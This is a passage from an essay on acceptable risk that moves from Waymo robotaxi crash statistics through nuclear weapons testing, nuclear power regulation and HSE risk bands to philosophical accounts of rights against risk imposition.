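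Other choices could favour Waymo, since the comparison doesn't adjust for time of day and the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. The age of the cars seems to explain little of the difference. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles found that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models. A larger limitation is that the results cover only surface streets in cities with hardly any snow, so they provide little evidence of how the same software would perform on an icy country road or a motorway.

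Researchers outside the company have also found a large, though smaller, reduction. In *Rise of the machines*, published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that driverless car companies filed from 2021 to 2024. Companies must report tiny scrapes that most drivers would ignore, so the researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each crash. On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers in the same areas. They ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often, and other vehicles ran into them 40% less often.

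These judgements are subjective, and Teoh and colleagues still had to rely on Waymo for the number of miles. Their figure is lower than Waymo's, but the two are compatible because theirs includes many milder crashes. They couldn't assess Waymo's competitors because those companies don't publish enough about how far their cars drive.

Nobody can yet say how much Waymo reduces deaths. Human drivers might cause about three deaths over 271 million miles, which is too few for a reliable comparison. The company says it hasn't driven far enough to report deaths separately. Reyes (2026), in *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?*, counts three fatal crashes involving Waymo vehicles up to August 2026 and finds no proof that a Waymo caused any of them.

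The first happened in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. The second happened in Tempe, Arizona, that September. Tempe Police's *Timeline Shows 19-Year-Old at Tempe Tavern Before Fatal Hit-and-Run* (2025) describes how an 18-year-old motorcyclist collided with a turning self-driving car and another driver hit him seconds later and fled. Waymo reported that its car had slowed to 8 miles per hour and that the motorcycle struck its rear corner. As Reyes notes, the charge against the driver who fled doesn't explain the collision with the Waymo, so Waymo's part is least clear in this case.

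The third death was in Dallas on 7 August 2026. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, reports that an SUV travelling at about 35 miles per hour hit a man crossing the street and threw him some 30 feet into the path of an empty Waymo. The robotaxi had detected him from 150 feet away and slowed to about 5 miles per hour before he struck its side. A four-vehicle crash in Phoenix on 16 November may lead to a fourth death. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis* reports that a speeding driver hit a stationary Waymo and suffered life-threatening injuries.

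### "We say 'when'"

Two of these deaths had already happened when Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, spoke at a technology conference in San Francisco in October 2025. According to The Independent's *Waymo co-CEO says society will accept a death*, the journalist Kirsten Korosec asked her whether society would accept a death "potentially caused by a robot" if a Waymo were directly involved in a fatal crash but robotaxis had reduced road deaths overall. Mawakana replied, "I think that society will." She added that the challenge was making sure society holds companies to a high enough safety standard. She also said that people at Waymo discuss when such a crash will happen, not whether it will, and plan for it.

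Headlines left out most of this. Futurism's *Waymo CEO Says Society Is Ready* reported her as saying that society was ready for one of the company's cars to kill someone, and called the remark "strikingly mask-off utilitarian discourse". It also conceded that the logic was hard to dispute if the cars are safer than human drivers. Mawakana was predicting how the public would react under a condition set by the question, not saying that people ought to accept any death that a robotaxi causes. A company that expects deaths and plans for them is behaving better than one that denies they could happen.

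Her prediction is plausible but not certain, because the public has rejected driverless cars after a single crash before. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe while its human supervisor looked at a phone. Federal investigators blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture" as well as the supervisor, according to NBC Bay Area. In 2023 a human driver knocked a woman into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company, and the robotaxi dragged her about 20 feet. Teoh and colleagues write that these two crashes were enough to damage public confidence and shut both programmes down.

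Cruise's conduct after the crash seems to have mattered as much as the injury. The first collision wasn't Cruise's fault, but regulators found that the company had not been open with them about the dragging. The similar crash in Dallas caused much less trouble for Waymo, which quickly published its car's speed and movements. Mawakana was asked about a death that a Waymo clearly caused, however, and her prediction has not yet been tested in such a case.

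### When different people die

Even if driverless cars halve the number of road deaths, they will kill some people who would have survived among human drivers. Suppose they cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 20,000, and 5,000 of those 20,000 people would otherwise have lived. The change would save 25,000 people a year and kill 5,000 others.

A lower total number of deaths is a strong justification if everyone's risk falls, as it does for a child who receives the rotavirus vaccine, but a much weaker one if passengers become safer and pedestrians less safe. Waymo's results are reassuring because its injury crashes fell by 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. All three groups seem to be safer, though most of these people never agreed to share the road with driverless cars.

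Even when a broad group is better off, some people in it can be worse off. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a nine-year-old who ran out from behind a parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6, and the NTSB, the federal agency investigating the crash, reports that the child had minor injuries. Few people could have braked faster. But a cautious driver might have been going more slowly outside a school, and a child hurt because the car was going faster than that would have a fair complaint, even if the car were much safer than the average driver.

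Fewer deaths can't settle everything, and the clearest reason is still the one from the Pinto case. A car that is safer overall may still have a particular fault that its maker knows about and could fix. Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing, and the company recalled the software in December 2025. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that in November 2026 the regulator began examining whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix on every car. The company reported no collisions. If one of these cars did kill a child, the crashes that Waymo had prevented would not excuse the failure, just as the lives saved by polio vaccines did not excuse Cutter's faulty batches.

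Software can spread such faults widely, but it also makes them easier to correct. A careless human driver endangers the people nearby, but thousands of robotaxis run the same program, so one bad update could cause similar crashes in several cities on the same day. The company can also take every car off the road within hours, or update all of them to avoid a mistake one of them made. Regulators could never require that of human drivers, so they have good grounds to demand more from Waymo than a lower average crash rate.

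## Nuclear tests, nuclear power and the search for a tolerable level of risk, 1945 to the present

A serious nuclear accident can endanger far more people at once than a faulty robotaxi update. The physicists who designed the first atomic bomb asked whether a single explosion could burn the Earth's entire atmosphere. Engineers and regulators later had to decide how much risk the public should bear from nuclear power stations, and other dangerous industries now use many of the rules they worked out.

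### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, so if each reaction heated the nearby air enough to start more, fusion could spread around the world. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific head of the bomb project, was worried enough to travel to Michigan to discuss it with Arthur Compton, another of the project's leaders. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work, soon found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. According to the science magazine Nautilus, he later said he "didn't believe it from the first minute".

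Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote the best-known version of the calculation in a report in August 1946, a year after the first explosion. They compared how fast fusion would heat the air with how fast the air would lose energy through radiation from hot electrons, which escapes because air is transparent. The burning can spread only if heating outpaces this loss. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they chose the most dangerous plausible values. Even with those values, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature.

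The margin between energy losses and gains shrank as the air got hotter, and at about 100 billion degrees the losses were only 1.6 times the gains. But a bomb would have to heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius to that temperature, which would take roughly a million times the energy of the first bomb. The physicists still allowed for a "distant possibility" that air might burn in some less simple way. They called further work "highly desirable" because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Calculations in 1979 ruled out ignition of the air or the oceans under any circumstances.

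In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth were more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her article and Bethe's later reply that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". Buck's account may be unreliable, since many of the remarks she attributed to Compton repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives the odds as one in three million, a ninth of Buck's figure.

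If Buck was right, Compton was prepared to accept a three-in-a-million risk to the roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, or nearly 7,000 expected deaths. Bethe was right about the air, but whoever approved the test still had to consider how likely it was that the physicists had made a mistake. Weapons designers did make a serious one in 1954, when they overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium and the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the predicted force. Few people could honestly put the chance of error in a new calculation below three in a million, although the enormous gap between the energy required and the energy available left room for large errors.

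The first nuclear test, Trinity, took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 without the public's knowledge. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares the decision to go ahead with the test to the release of powerful AI models, but the doubts he quotes from the Konopinski report date from a year after the test.

The real danger turned out to be radioactive fallout. Nearly half a million people lived within 150 miles of the explosion, some only 12 miles away, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Collateral damage* (2023). KSUT's *Survivors of the Trinity nuclear test weren't warned, then were lied to* (2021) says that General Leslie Groves and other leaders chose not to warn or evacuate them, to keep the bomb secret. Officials blamed the blast on an ammunition accident, so families didn't know to avoid contaminated food or the rainwater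 they collected from their roofs. According to the National Park Service's *Trinity Test Downwinders*, officials also collected no data on civilians' exposure for fear of alarming them, which makes it very hard to say how many people the fallout killed. Congress didn't make these New Mexicans eligible for compensation until July 2025.

### Starr's attempt to infer acceptable risk from behaviour

Nobody asked the people living near the Trinity test site what risk they would accept. In 1969 Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the bomb and then on commercial nuclear power, proposed to infer what risks the public would accept from its existing behaviour. He assumed that society had found, by trial and error, an "essentially optimum" balance between the risks and benefits of each activity. He took death rates from accident records, estimated benefits from what people spent on an activity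 or what it added to their incomes, and looked for a pattern.

Starr concluded that the public accepts risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones that bring the same benefit. He also found that the accepted risk rose roughly with the cube of the benefit, so people would tolerate eight times the risk for twice the benefit. For nuclear power, he proposed that nobody's risk should exceed about 1 in 10,000 a year, which he considered a normal risk of everyday life, and that designers should aim for about a hundredth of the risk from natural hazards. Khlaaf and West, who quote this proposal in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), want publicly agreed limits for AI too.

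Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reanalysed Starr's data and could not reproduce his pattern. In their analysis, risk rose with roughly the square of the benefit for voluntary activities and with the sixth power for involuntary ones. The two curves crossed, so no single ratio separated them. The involuntary group contained only four items: cars, airliners, electric power and natural hazards. Few people would call flying involuntary, and Starr had placed natural hazards on his graph arbitrarily, since they bring no benefit.

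Starr's results also depended heavily on how he valued benefits. He put the benefit of electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, but Otway and Cohen showed that another reasonable method gave about $100. Under his cube rule, that tenfold difference would change the acceptable risk a thousandfold.

### Asking people directly

Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues tested Starr's assumptions in 1978 with a questionnaire. They asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to judge 30 activities and technologies. Between them, the participants estimated each one's benefit to society and its existing risk, and said how much safer it would have to be, or how much riskier it could become, to reach an acceptable level. They also rated nine features of each risk, such as whether people took it voluntarily and how much they dreaded it.

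The participants thought most existing risks were too high, which contradicts the assumption that society had already found the right balance. They also saw little connection between how risky an activity was and how much good it did. But they considered higher risks acceptable when the benefits were greater, which supports part of Starr's theory.

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, report that people's answers depended on whether a risk was familiar, controllable, fairly shared and able to cause a catastrophe, as well as on whether it was voluntary. Voluntary risks also tend to be familiar and controllable, so even a real thousandfold gap wouldn't prove that people were responding to choice itself.

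Nuclear power had almost every feature that people disliked. In the surveys described in *Rating the Risks*, students and League members ranked it the riskiest of 30 items, while experts ranked it far lower. The experts' ratings closely followed the number of deaths in an average year. Ordinary people gave more weight to disasters, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000 deaths from nuclear power in a disastrous year.

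The Reactor Safety Study, a large American government analysis from 1975, estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and some 45,000 later deaths from cancer. It put the odds of such an accident at about one in two million a year for 100 reactors. In January 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary, after reviewers found that the uncertainties were larger than the study had stated. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down.

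Starr's basic mistake was to infer that a risk is acceptable because people accept it. People live with many risks that they don't know about, can't afford to avoid or have no power to change. The families who drank contaminated rainwater after Trinity accepted the risk only in the sense that they didn't prevent it. Even an informed choice depends on the alternatives. Workers may take a dangerous job because they can't find a safer one, and a risk may stop being acceptable once someone invents a cheap way to reduce it.

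Surveys have the opposite weakness, because respondents can say that everything should be safer without giving anything up. Some of the League members might have answered differently if they had to choose between a safer technology and a lower electricity bill.

### Limits on the risk to one person

Fischhoff later wrote, in *Acceptable Risk*, that an acceptable level of risk is perhaps the most widely sought quantity in managing dangerous technologies. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published its answer for nuclear power stations in 1988 and extended it to other industries in 2001. It uses three bands:

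| Band | One person's yearly risk of death | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop, except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Keep the risk low, usually without major new measures |

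The duty in the middle band comes from a 1949 court case about a miner who died when an unsupported tunnel collapsed. The judges held that an employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. This is stricter than Learned Hand's test of negligence, which allows a precaution to be refused if its cost exceeds the risk by any amount.

Suppose a gas terminal stands beside a village of 1,000 people and has a 1-in-20,000 chance each year of exploding and killing them all. Each resident's risk is also 1 in 20,000, which is in the tolerable band, and expected deaths are 0.05 a year. New valves would halve the risk for 20 years, avoiding 0.05 × ½ × 20 = 0.5 expected deaths. If officials value each death avoided at £2 million, roughly the British figure, the valves are worth £1 million.

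If the valves cost £2.5 million, ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject them. HSE sets no fixed multiple for gross disproportion, but if it required spending of up to three times the benefit, the company would have to install the valves. The residents' risk would then be 1 in 40,000, still in the tolerable band, so the company would have to keep looking for improvements. It would not have to spend £50 million on moving the terminal, since that would prevent only another 0.5 expected deaths.

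HSE partly repeated Starr's reasoning when it set its limits. It chose 1 in 10,000 for the public with the risk of dying on the roads in mind, and the risk on British roads has since fallen to about a quarter of that level. But the duty to keep reducing tolerable risks answers the fallacy well, because a company can't defend a danger merely by showing that people already live with it.

The NRC compares nuclear power with other dangers more openly. Under the safety goals it adopted in 1986, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death for people living near a plant, and the plant should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. The NRC translates these into yearly risks of about 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000. It uses the goals to guide its rules, not as legal limits for each plant.

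### Limits on disasters

Limits on individual risk don't account for whether many people would die in the same accident, so regulators also draw curves showing how often accidents may kill at least a given number of people. Under HSE's guideline, an accident at a single industrial site that kills 50 or more people should happen less than once in 5,000 years.

This gives only one point on a curve, and regulators have to decide how much rarer larger accidents must be. One option is to require an accident with ten times as many deaths to be ten times rarer. Dutch officials chose a stricter guideline, under which it must be 100 times rarer:

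| Deaths in one accident | HSE's point, extended so that ten times the deaths must be ten times rarer | Dutch guideline |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |

The gas terminal meets HSE's guideline for 50 deaths but fails both the British and Dutch tests for 1,000. Even with the new valves, its risk would be 2.5 times the limit on the extended British curve and 25,000 times the Dutch limit. Two rich and careful countries could judge the same terminal very differently, and no measurement could settle which was right, because they would disagree about how much worse one large disaster is than several small ones.

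It is also hard to know whether a plant meets a limit of one in a billion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of three safety valves, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing. Multiplying these chances suggests a one-in-a-billion chance that all three will fail together, but a single fire could destroy them all. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, a single tsunami knocked out most of the backup generators, and three reactors melted down.

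The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims to keep each reactor's chance of serious core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year. Worldwide, at least five power reactors have melted down in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation, or about one every 4,000 reactor-years. Newer designs should do better, but the record is good reason to be sceptical of very small calculated risks.

### Deaths from producing electricity

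The NRC's 1986 goals also say that the risk to society from nuclear power should be no greater than the risk from other ways of generating electricity. Nuclear power easily meets this standard when the alternative is coal. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data, a research website, has compiled estimates of deaths from accidents and air pollution for each terawatt-hour, roughly what 150,000 Europeans use in a year:

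| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Oil | 18.4 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

Generating all the electricity for a town of 150,000 people from coal would cause about 25 deaths a year, compared with three a year from gas and one every 33 years from nuclear power. These figures leave out deaths from climate change, which would raise the totals for coal, oil and gas.

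The nuclear figure includes Chernobyl and Fukushima, but nobody knows how many people will eventually die of cancer because of Chernobyl. WHO has estimated up to 9,000 deaths. Reactors have produced roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours so far, so every extra 10,000 deaths would add 0.1 deaths per terawatt-hour to the nuclear rate. Even 60,000 deaths would raise it only to about 0.6, well below gas. The differences between nuclear, wind and solar are too small to be meaningful.

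The figure for coal comes from a 2007 study of European power stations, and cleaner plants now cause far fewer deaths. In 2023 Lucas Henneman and colleagues estimated how many Americans aged 65 or over had died from fine particles released by coal plants. Deaths averaged about 43,000 a year from 1999 to 2007 but fell to 1,600 in 2020, as plants closed or installed equipment to remove sulphur. Dividing by the electricity produced gives about 22 deaths per terawatt-hour in the earlier period and two in 2020, which is still far higher than the rate for nuclear power.

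Most deaths from hydropower come from a single disaster in 1975, when the Banqiao dam and others in China failed during a typhoon. The flooding and its aftermath killed an estimated 171,000 people. Without that disaster, hydropower would be about as safe as wind. An average death rate calculated in 1974 would have missed most of the danger, and the same could be true of any technology whose worst accident hasn't happened yet.

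### Why regulators are stricter with nuclear power than with coal

From 1999 to 2007, coal pollution gave the average American over 65 a yearly risk of death of roughly 1 in 850. That is more than ten times Britain's limit for the public and hundreds of times the NRC's goals for people living near a reactor. American regulators tightened the rules on coal during those years, but they would not have licensed a reactor that did so much harm in normal operation.

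The standards differ partly because coal's victims are as hard to identify as people who die waiting for a new drug. They die of ordinary heart and lung diseases, and no doctor can show that a particular patient would have lived without the pollution. Coal was also well established before anyone could measure this harm, whereas nuclear power was new and people associated it with bombs and official secrecy. These facts help to explain the different standards but don't justify them, since a death from coal is just as bad when nobody can trace it.

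A better justification is that large accidents do harm beyond the deaths they cause. They can overwhelm hospitals, destroy whole communities and make land uninhabitable. More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes after Fukushima. The Japanese government has attributed one death there to radiation but over 2,000 to the evacuation and its effects. Many of those 2,000 were old people whose care the evacuation disrupted. These deaths are a reason to plan evacuations better and to avoid them where the radiation risk is small.

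Some analysts try to capture the extra harm by counting *N* deaths in one accident as *N* to the power α, where α is greater than one. If α were 2, a disaster that killed 100 people would count as much as 10,000 separate deaths, and a government could justify letting 9,000 people die in separate accidents to prevent it. That is very hard to defend, because dying alongside others isn't 100 times worse for each victim. Slovic and colleagues also warn that giving extra weight to disasters takes money away from preventing smaller accidents.

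They think the formula leaves out what people can learn from an accident about future risk. Three Mile Island killed nobody immediately, yet it transformed the nuclear industry because it suggested that engineers understood reactors less well than they had claimed. The researchers asked 21 women to rate ten imaginary accidents. The women's estimates of suffering depended on the number of deaths, but how much they would worry and how much effort they wanted put into prevention depended more on whether the accident revealed a new danger.

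This reaction is sensible because an unexpected reactor failure may mean that dozens of similar reactors are less safe than their designers calculated, whereas a bus skidding on ice reveals little about other buses. Regulators therefore have good reason to investigate small nuclear accidents thoroughly and to leave a wide margin for error. But they should count evacuations, lost land and new evidence of danger separately from deaths, because a multiplier on deaths would give the same weight to a disaster from which people learned nothing.

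Strict nuclear safety standards can also cause deaths when they keep dirtier power stations running. After Fukushima, Germany decided to close all its reactors by 2022. Stephen Jarvis and colleagues estimated that the closures led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly from air pollution, because fossil fuels replaced much of the lost electricity. The toll would be lower in a country that could replace its reactors with wind and solar power.

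In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider its requirement to keep radiation exposure as low as reasonably achievable, which is similar to the British duty. Dropping precautions that add almost no safety could save lives if it led to new reactors that replaced coal. But Japan shut down all its reactors after Fukushima and burned more fossil fuel, so a change that made another major accident much more likely could keep coal plants open.

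## Rights, expected value and the problem of risk, 1974 to 2024

A regulator who tolerates a one-in-a-million risk assumes that some chance of killing people is small enough to allow. This is hard to reconcile with the belief that everyone has a right not to be killed. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick described rights as a boundary around each person that others may not cross without permission. He asked how unlikely a crossing must be before imposing the risk of it no longer violates the person's rights.

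One view is that if Ann has a right that Ben not kill her, she has a right that he do nothing to make her death more likely, however slightly. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on risk, says that such a strict right would make society impossible, since Ben could not even drive in the town where Ann lives. Asking for permission wouldn't help, because any resident could veto all driving. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. It is worst in modern societies, where, as Steigleder (2012) notes in *Risk and Rights*, people's actions constantly create risks for others.

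### Why a threshold looks arbitrary

The obvious repair is to count a risk as a rights violation only if its expected harm (probability times severity) reaches a threshold. Nozick could find no principled way to set that threshold. People who believe in natural rights think that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so they recognise no minimum for harms that are certain. If they set the threshold at the theft of a penny and counted death as a billion times worse, the highest permissible risk of death would be one in a billion, a thousand times stricter than the level British regulators call broadly acceptable.

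Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, describes two further problems. In one example, someone loads one bullet into one of 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, picks a revolver at random and fires it at a sleeping stranger. The chance of killing the stranger is 1 in 600,000. If imposing a risk violates rights only above a threshold of 1 in 500,000, the shot violates nobody's rights. Yet no amount of fun could justify it, and a bystander could rightly use force to stop it.

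The other problem, which Smith takes from the philosopher David McCarthy, concerns a man with a toxic chemical to get rid of. If he dumps it in a pond he shares with one neighbour, the neighbour has a 1-in-1,000 chance of harm. If he dumps it in a river, each of a million people downstream has a 1-in-a-million chance of harm. A threshold between these figures makes the river the better choice, although dumping there has about a 63% chance of harming at least one person. Under such a threshold, polluters could respect everyone's rights by spreading the danger more widely.

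McCarthy concludes that imposing any risk on someone infringes their rights, but that people may infringe rights when they have strong enough reasons, as when a dying person takes a stranger's medicine without asking. This view therefore doesn't forbid all risky activity. Smith objects that it makes rights too easy to override. A toaster has perhaps a one-in-billions chance of starting a fire that kills a neighbour, so making toast would infringe the neighbour's rights, and wanting toast would be a good enough reason to do it. McCarthy can answer that such a tiny infringement needs only a tiny justification, but the right then adds little to an ordinary comparison of risks and benefits.

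### Compensation and fear

Nozick also considered letting people cross each other's boundaries as long as they paid full compensation afterwards. He thought this would divide the gains unfairly, because the person crossing would pay just enough to leave the victim no worse off and keep the rest. It would also make people afraid. Someone might think a neighbour lucky to have received $2,000 for a broken arm, but would spend the next month in dread if a stranger said he might break their arm that month and would pay them the same amount if he did. Attackers could compensate their victims for this fear, but nobody would compensate everyone who was afraid but never attacked.

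Fear is a poor guide to small risks, though. Nozick noted that a single risky act may be so unlikely to hurt anyone that it causes no fear, while thousands of such acts together are frightening. Steigleder adds that people's fears may be unreasonable and that people often don't know about a risk. Officials hid the fallout from families living near the Trinity test, so the families weren't afraid of it, but the secrecy made the officials' conduct worse.

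Governments could ban a risky activity, or allow it if those who take part compensate either everyone they harm or everyone they expose to the risk. Money can't compensate the dead, but Nozick pointed out that people could sell the right to the payment while they were alive. If a company had to pay $5 million for each death and someone faced a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, an investor might buy that person's claim for up to $500. Each exposed person would then receive something, although $500 is not full compensation for someone who dies.

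Charles Fried had proposed a simpler system, in which people allow each other to impose the normal risks of daily life without compensation. Nozick thought that compensating everyone for each risk would be fairer but enormously expensive to administer. He also saw that Fried's system is unfair to children, who may be killed by drivers before they are old enough to drive.

Bans can be unfair too. An epileptic might drive for a lifetime without hurting anyone, and losing the right to drive is a serious disadvantage in a country built around cars. Nozick therefore argued that the people made safer by a ban should pay for the epileptic's taxis or chauffeur.

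### Thomson's case against a right not to face risk

Judith Jarvis Thomson doubted that people needed a separate right against risk. In *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson (1990) held that people have a claim not to be harmed by others, even by accident, but she did not extend this claim to risk. If someone plays Russian roulette on a sleeping person who survives and never finds out, the sleeper has suffered no harm.

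Her main example is a landowner who throws a log onto a public road. A neighbour who walks there every morning sees it in time and steps over it. If every risk infringed a claim, the landowner would have wronged the neighbour and also a man in Hong Kong, who might have changed his plans, flown in and tripped. Restricting the claim to high risks doesn't solve the problem. The neighbour might have suffered a bruise, a broken arm or a broken neck, so no single harm's probability could settle whether the risk was high.

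Thomson thought that Russian roulette is wrong simply because it puts someone in great danger without a good reason, whereas throwing the log is wrong mainly because it is illegal. The law exists partly because roads would become far more dangerous if everybody dumped logs on them. If the town had set aside a little-used stretch of road for dumping, the landowner could have thrown the log there without doing wrong, even if the neighbour still chose to walk that way.

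This avoids paralysis for individual acts, since most drivers never kill anyone. It is less helpful for a government that opens a road network and can predict thousands of deaths. On Thomson's view, a driver who kills someone infringes that person's claim even without being at fault, so the government knows the roads will lead to such infringements every year. She allowed that people may infringe a claim for a good enough reason, but this leaves open how good the government's reason must be.

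### Adding up expected results

Utilitarians, the consequentialists who measure results by people's wellbeing, don't need a threshold. They usually compare policies by expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Others judge a decision by what actually happens. But that approach implies that if engineers send a heavy load over a bridge with a 50% chance of collapsing, and the bridge holds, they were right not to reinforce it.

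In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hansson gives two choices in which he thinks people could reasonably reject the option with fewer expected deaths:

| Choice | Option | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a disaster | 1-in-1,000 chance that one person dies | 1 ÷ 1,000 = 0.001 |
| | 1-in-100,000 chance that fifty people die | 50 ÷ 100,000 = 0.0005 |
| Sharing a danger | One person has a 0.9 chance of dying | 0.9 |
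| | Each of a hundred people has a 0.01 chance of dying | 100 × 0.01 = 1 |

If only the number of deaths matters, utilitarians must choose the possible disaster in the first pair and the concentrated danger in the second. Hansson objects that this rules out giving extra weight to preventing disasters or to sparing one person from a very high risk.

Utilitarians have a good reply about disasters. If officials faced the first choice 100,000 times, about 100 people would die if they always avoided the risk to fifty people, compared with 50 if they always accepted it. Utilitarians can also count a disaster's wider damage separately from the deaths, as with nuclear accidents. The argument from repetition is weaker when one disaster could prevent any later choices.

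Their reply about sharing danger is more surprising. Suppose the hundred people draw lots, and the loser faces the 90% risk of death. Before the draw, each person's chance of dying is 90% ÷ 100, or 0.9%, lower than the 1% each would face if they shared the danger. Everyone therefore has a reason to prefer the lottery, which suggests that the unfairness lies in how the victim is chosen, not in concentrating the risk on one person.

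But the loser of the lottery then has an excellent reason to refuse, and Hansson's example doesn't include a lottery. If officials pick someone, perhaps because of where that person lives, they lower the expected number of deaths from 1 to 0.9 by making one person bear all the risk. The chance that nobody dies is also 37% if a hundred people run separate 1% risks, compared with 10% if one person runs a 90% risk. Someone who wants to maximize that chance would share the risk, even though the expected number of deaths is higher.

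### Side effects

The doctrine of double effect judges foreseen deaths partly by what the person acting intends. Catholic theologians developed it from Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. It permits an act with a good and a bad effect on four conditions:

- The act is not wrong in itself.
- The person aims only at the good effect.
- The bad effect is not the means of achieving the good one.
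- The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

A pilot who bombs an arms factory, knowing that the explosion will kill people nearby, may meet all four conditions, but a pilot who kills the same number of civilians to frighten their government into surrendering can't meet them all.

Companies that sell cars or vaccines usually meet the first three conditions easily, which sets road deaths apart from the killings by Calabresi's deity. Ford, for example, didn't intend anyone to burn in a Pinto. Whether a company acts permissibly then depends on the fourth condition, but the doctrine provides no method for deciding when a benefit is important enough. The philosopher Michael Walzer proposed a stricter version in 1977, which also requires people to reduce the harm they foresee, even at some sacrifice to themselves. Ford would probably fail this test, since it knew of cheap ways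 to protect the fuel tank.

Causing a foreseen death can be wrong even when the benefit is much larger. In 1967 Philippa Foot imagined a hospital that could save five patients by making a gas, but making it would release deadly fumes into the room of a sixth patient who couldn't be moved. The death would be a side effect of saving more lives, but most people think the hospital must not make the gas. The doctrine of double effect therefore seems too permissive when the victim is known and gains nothing.

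Smith doubts that intentions explain much about the ethics of risk. McCarthy had suggested that someone who plays roulette with 100,000 revolvers intends to endanger the victim, while someone making toast merely foresees a tiny risk. Smith imagines a man with a broken toaster who is offered free toast if he plays the game on a stranger. The man wants only the toast, but his conduct is hardly better than if he wanted to endanger the stranger. Smith also imagines a man who makes toast only because he hopes to burn down his neighbour's house. His motive is vile, but the neighbour still couldn't justify breaking his fingers to stop him.

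### Killing and withholding

Foot explained the case of the gas by distinguishing doing harm from allowing it. The hospital would kill one patient if it made the gas and fail to save five if it did not. If killing is much harder to justify than failing to save, the people a technology kills should count for more than the people it saves.

Thomson even says that nobody has a claim to be saved. She imagines finding that a baby left on her doorstep overnight has died of cold. She would rightly feel terrible, but she would not have infringed the baby's claims.

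Applied strictly, the distinction might rule out a vaccine that saves a thousand children and kills one. But the vaccine differs from Foot's case because it gave every vaccinated child a better chance of surviving, while her sixth patient stood to gain nothing from the gas. The distinction is a stronger objection to a coal-fired power station whose pollution kills people in another country that gets none of the electricity.

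Whether withholding a technology counts as killing depends on who withholds it and how. Another of Thomson's examples is a railway worker who forgets to throw a switch, so that two trains collide. She thinks the worker caused the deaths by failing to do a job, whereas other people who also didn't throw the switch did not cause them. A company that never tries to develop a vaccine is like those other people. A regulator that fails to act on a finished application is more like the railway worker, because patients depend on the regulator to decide.

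A government that bans a drug stops willing sellers from supplying willing patients, which goes beyond failing to help. Similarly, someone who holds back a lifeguard while a swimmer drowns has done more than fail to save the swimmer. Holding the lifeguard back would be justified, though, if the rescue boat was about to run over other swimmers. In the same way, a government has a much better defence for withholding a product that endangers bystanders than for withholding one that endangers only the people who choose it.

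### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson accepts that everyone has a right not to face risks from other people's actions, but he treats this right as defeasible, meaning that other considerations can override it. He answers the difficult question of when they do by appealing to an exchange of risks, an idea that goes back to Hansson (2003), *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*. For example, Ann may put Ben at risk by driving because Ben may do the same to her.

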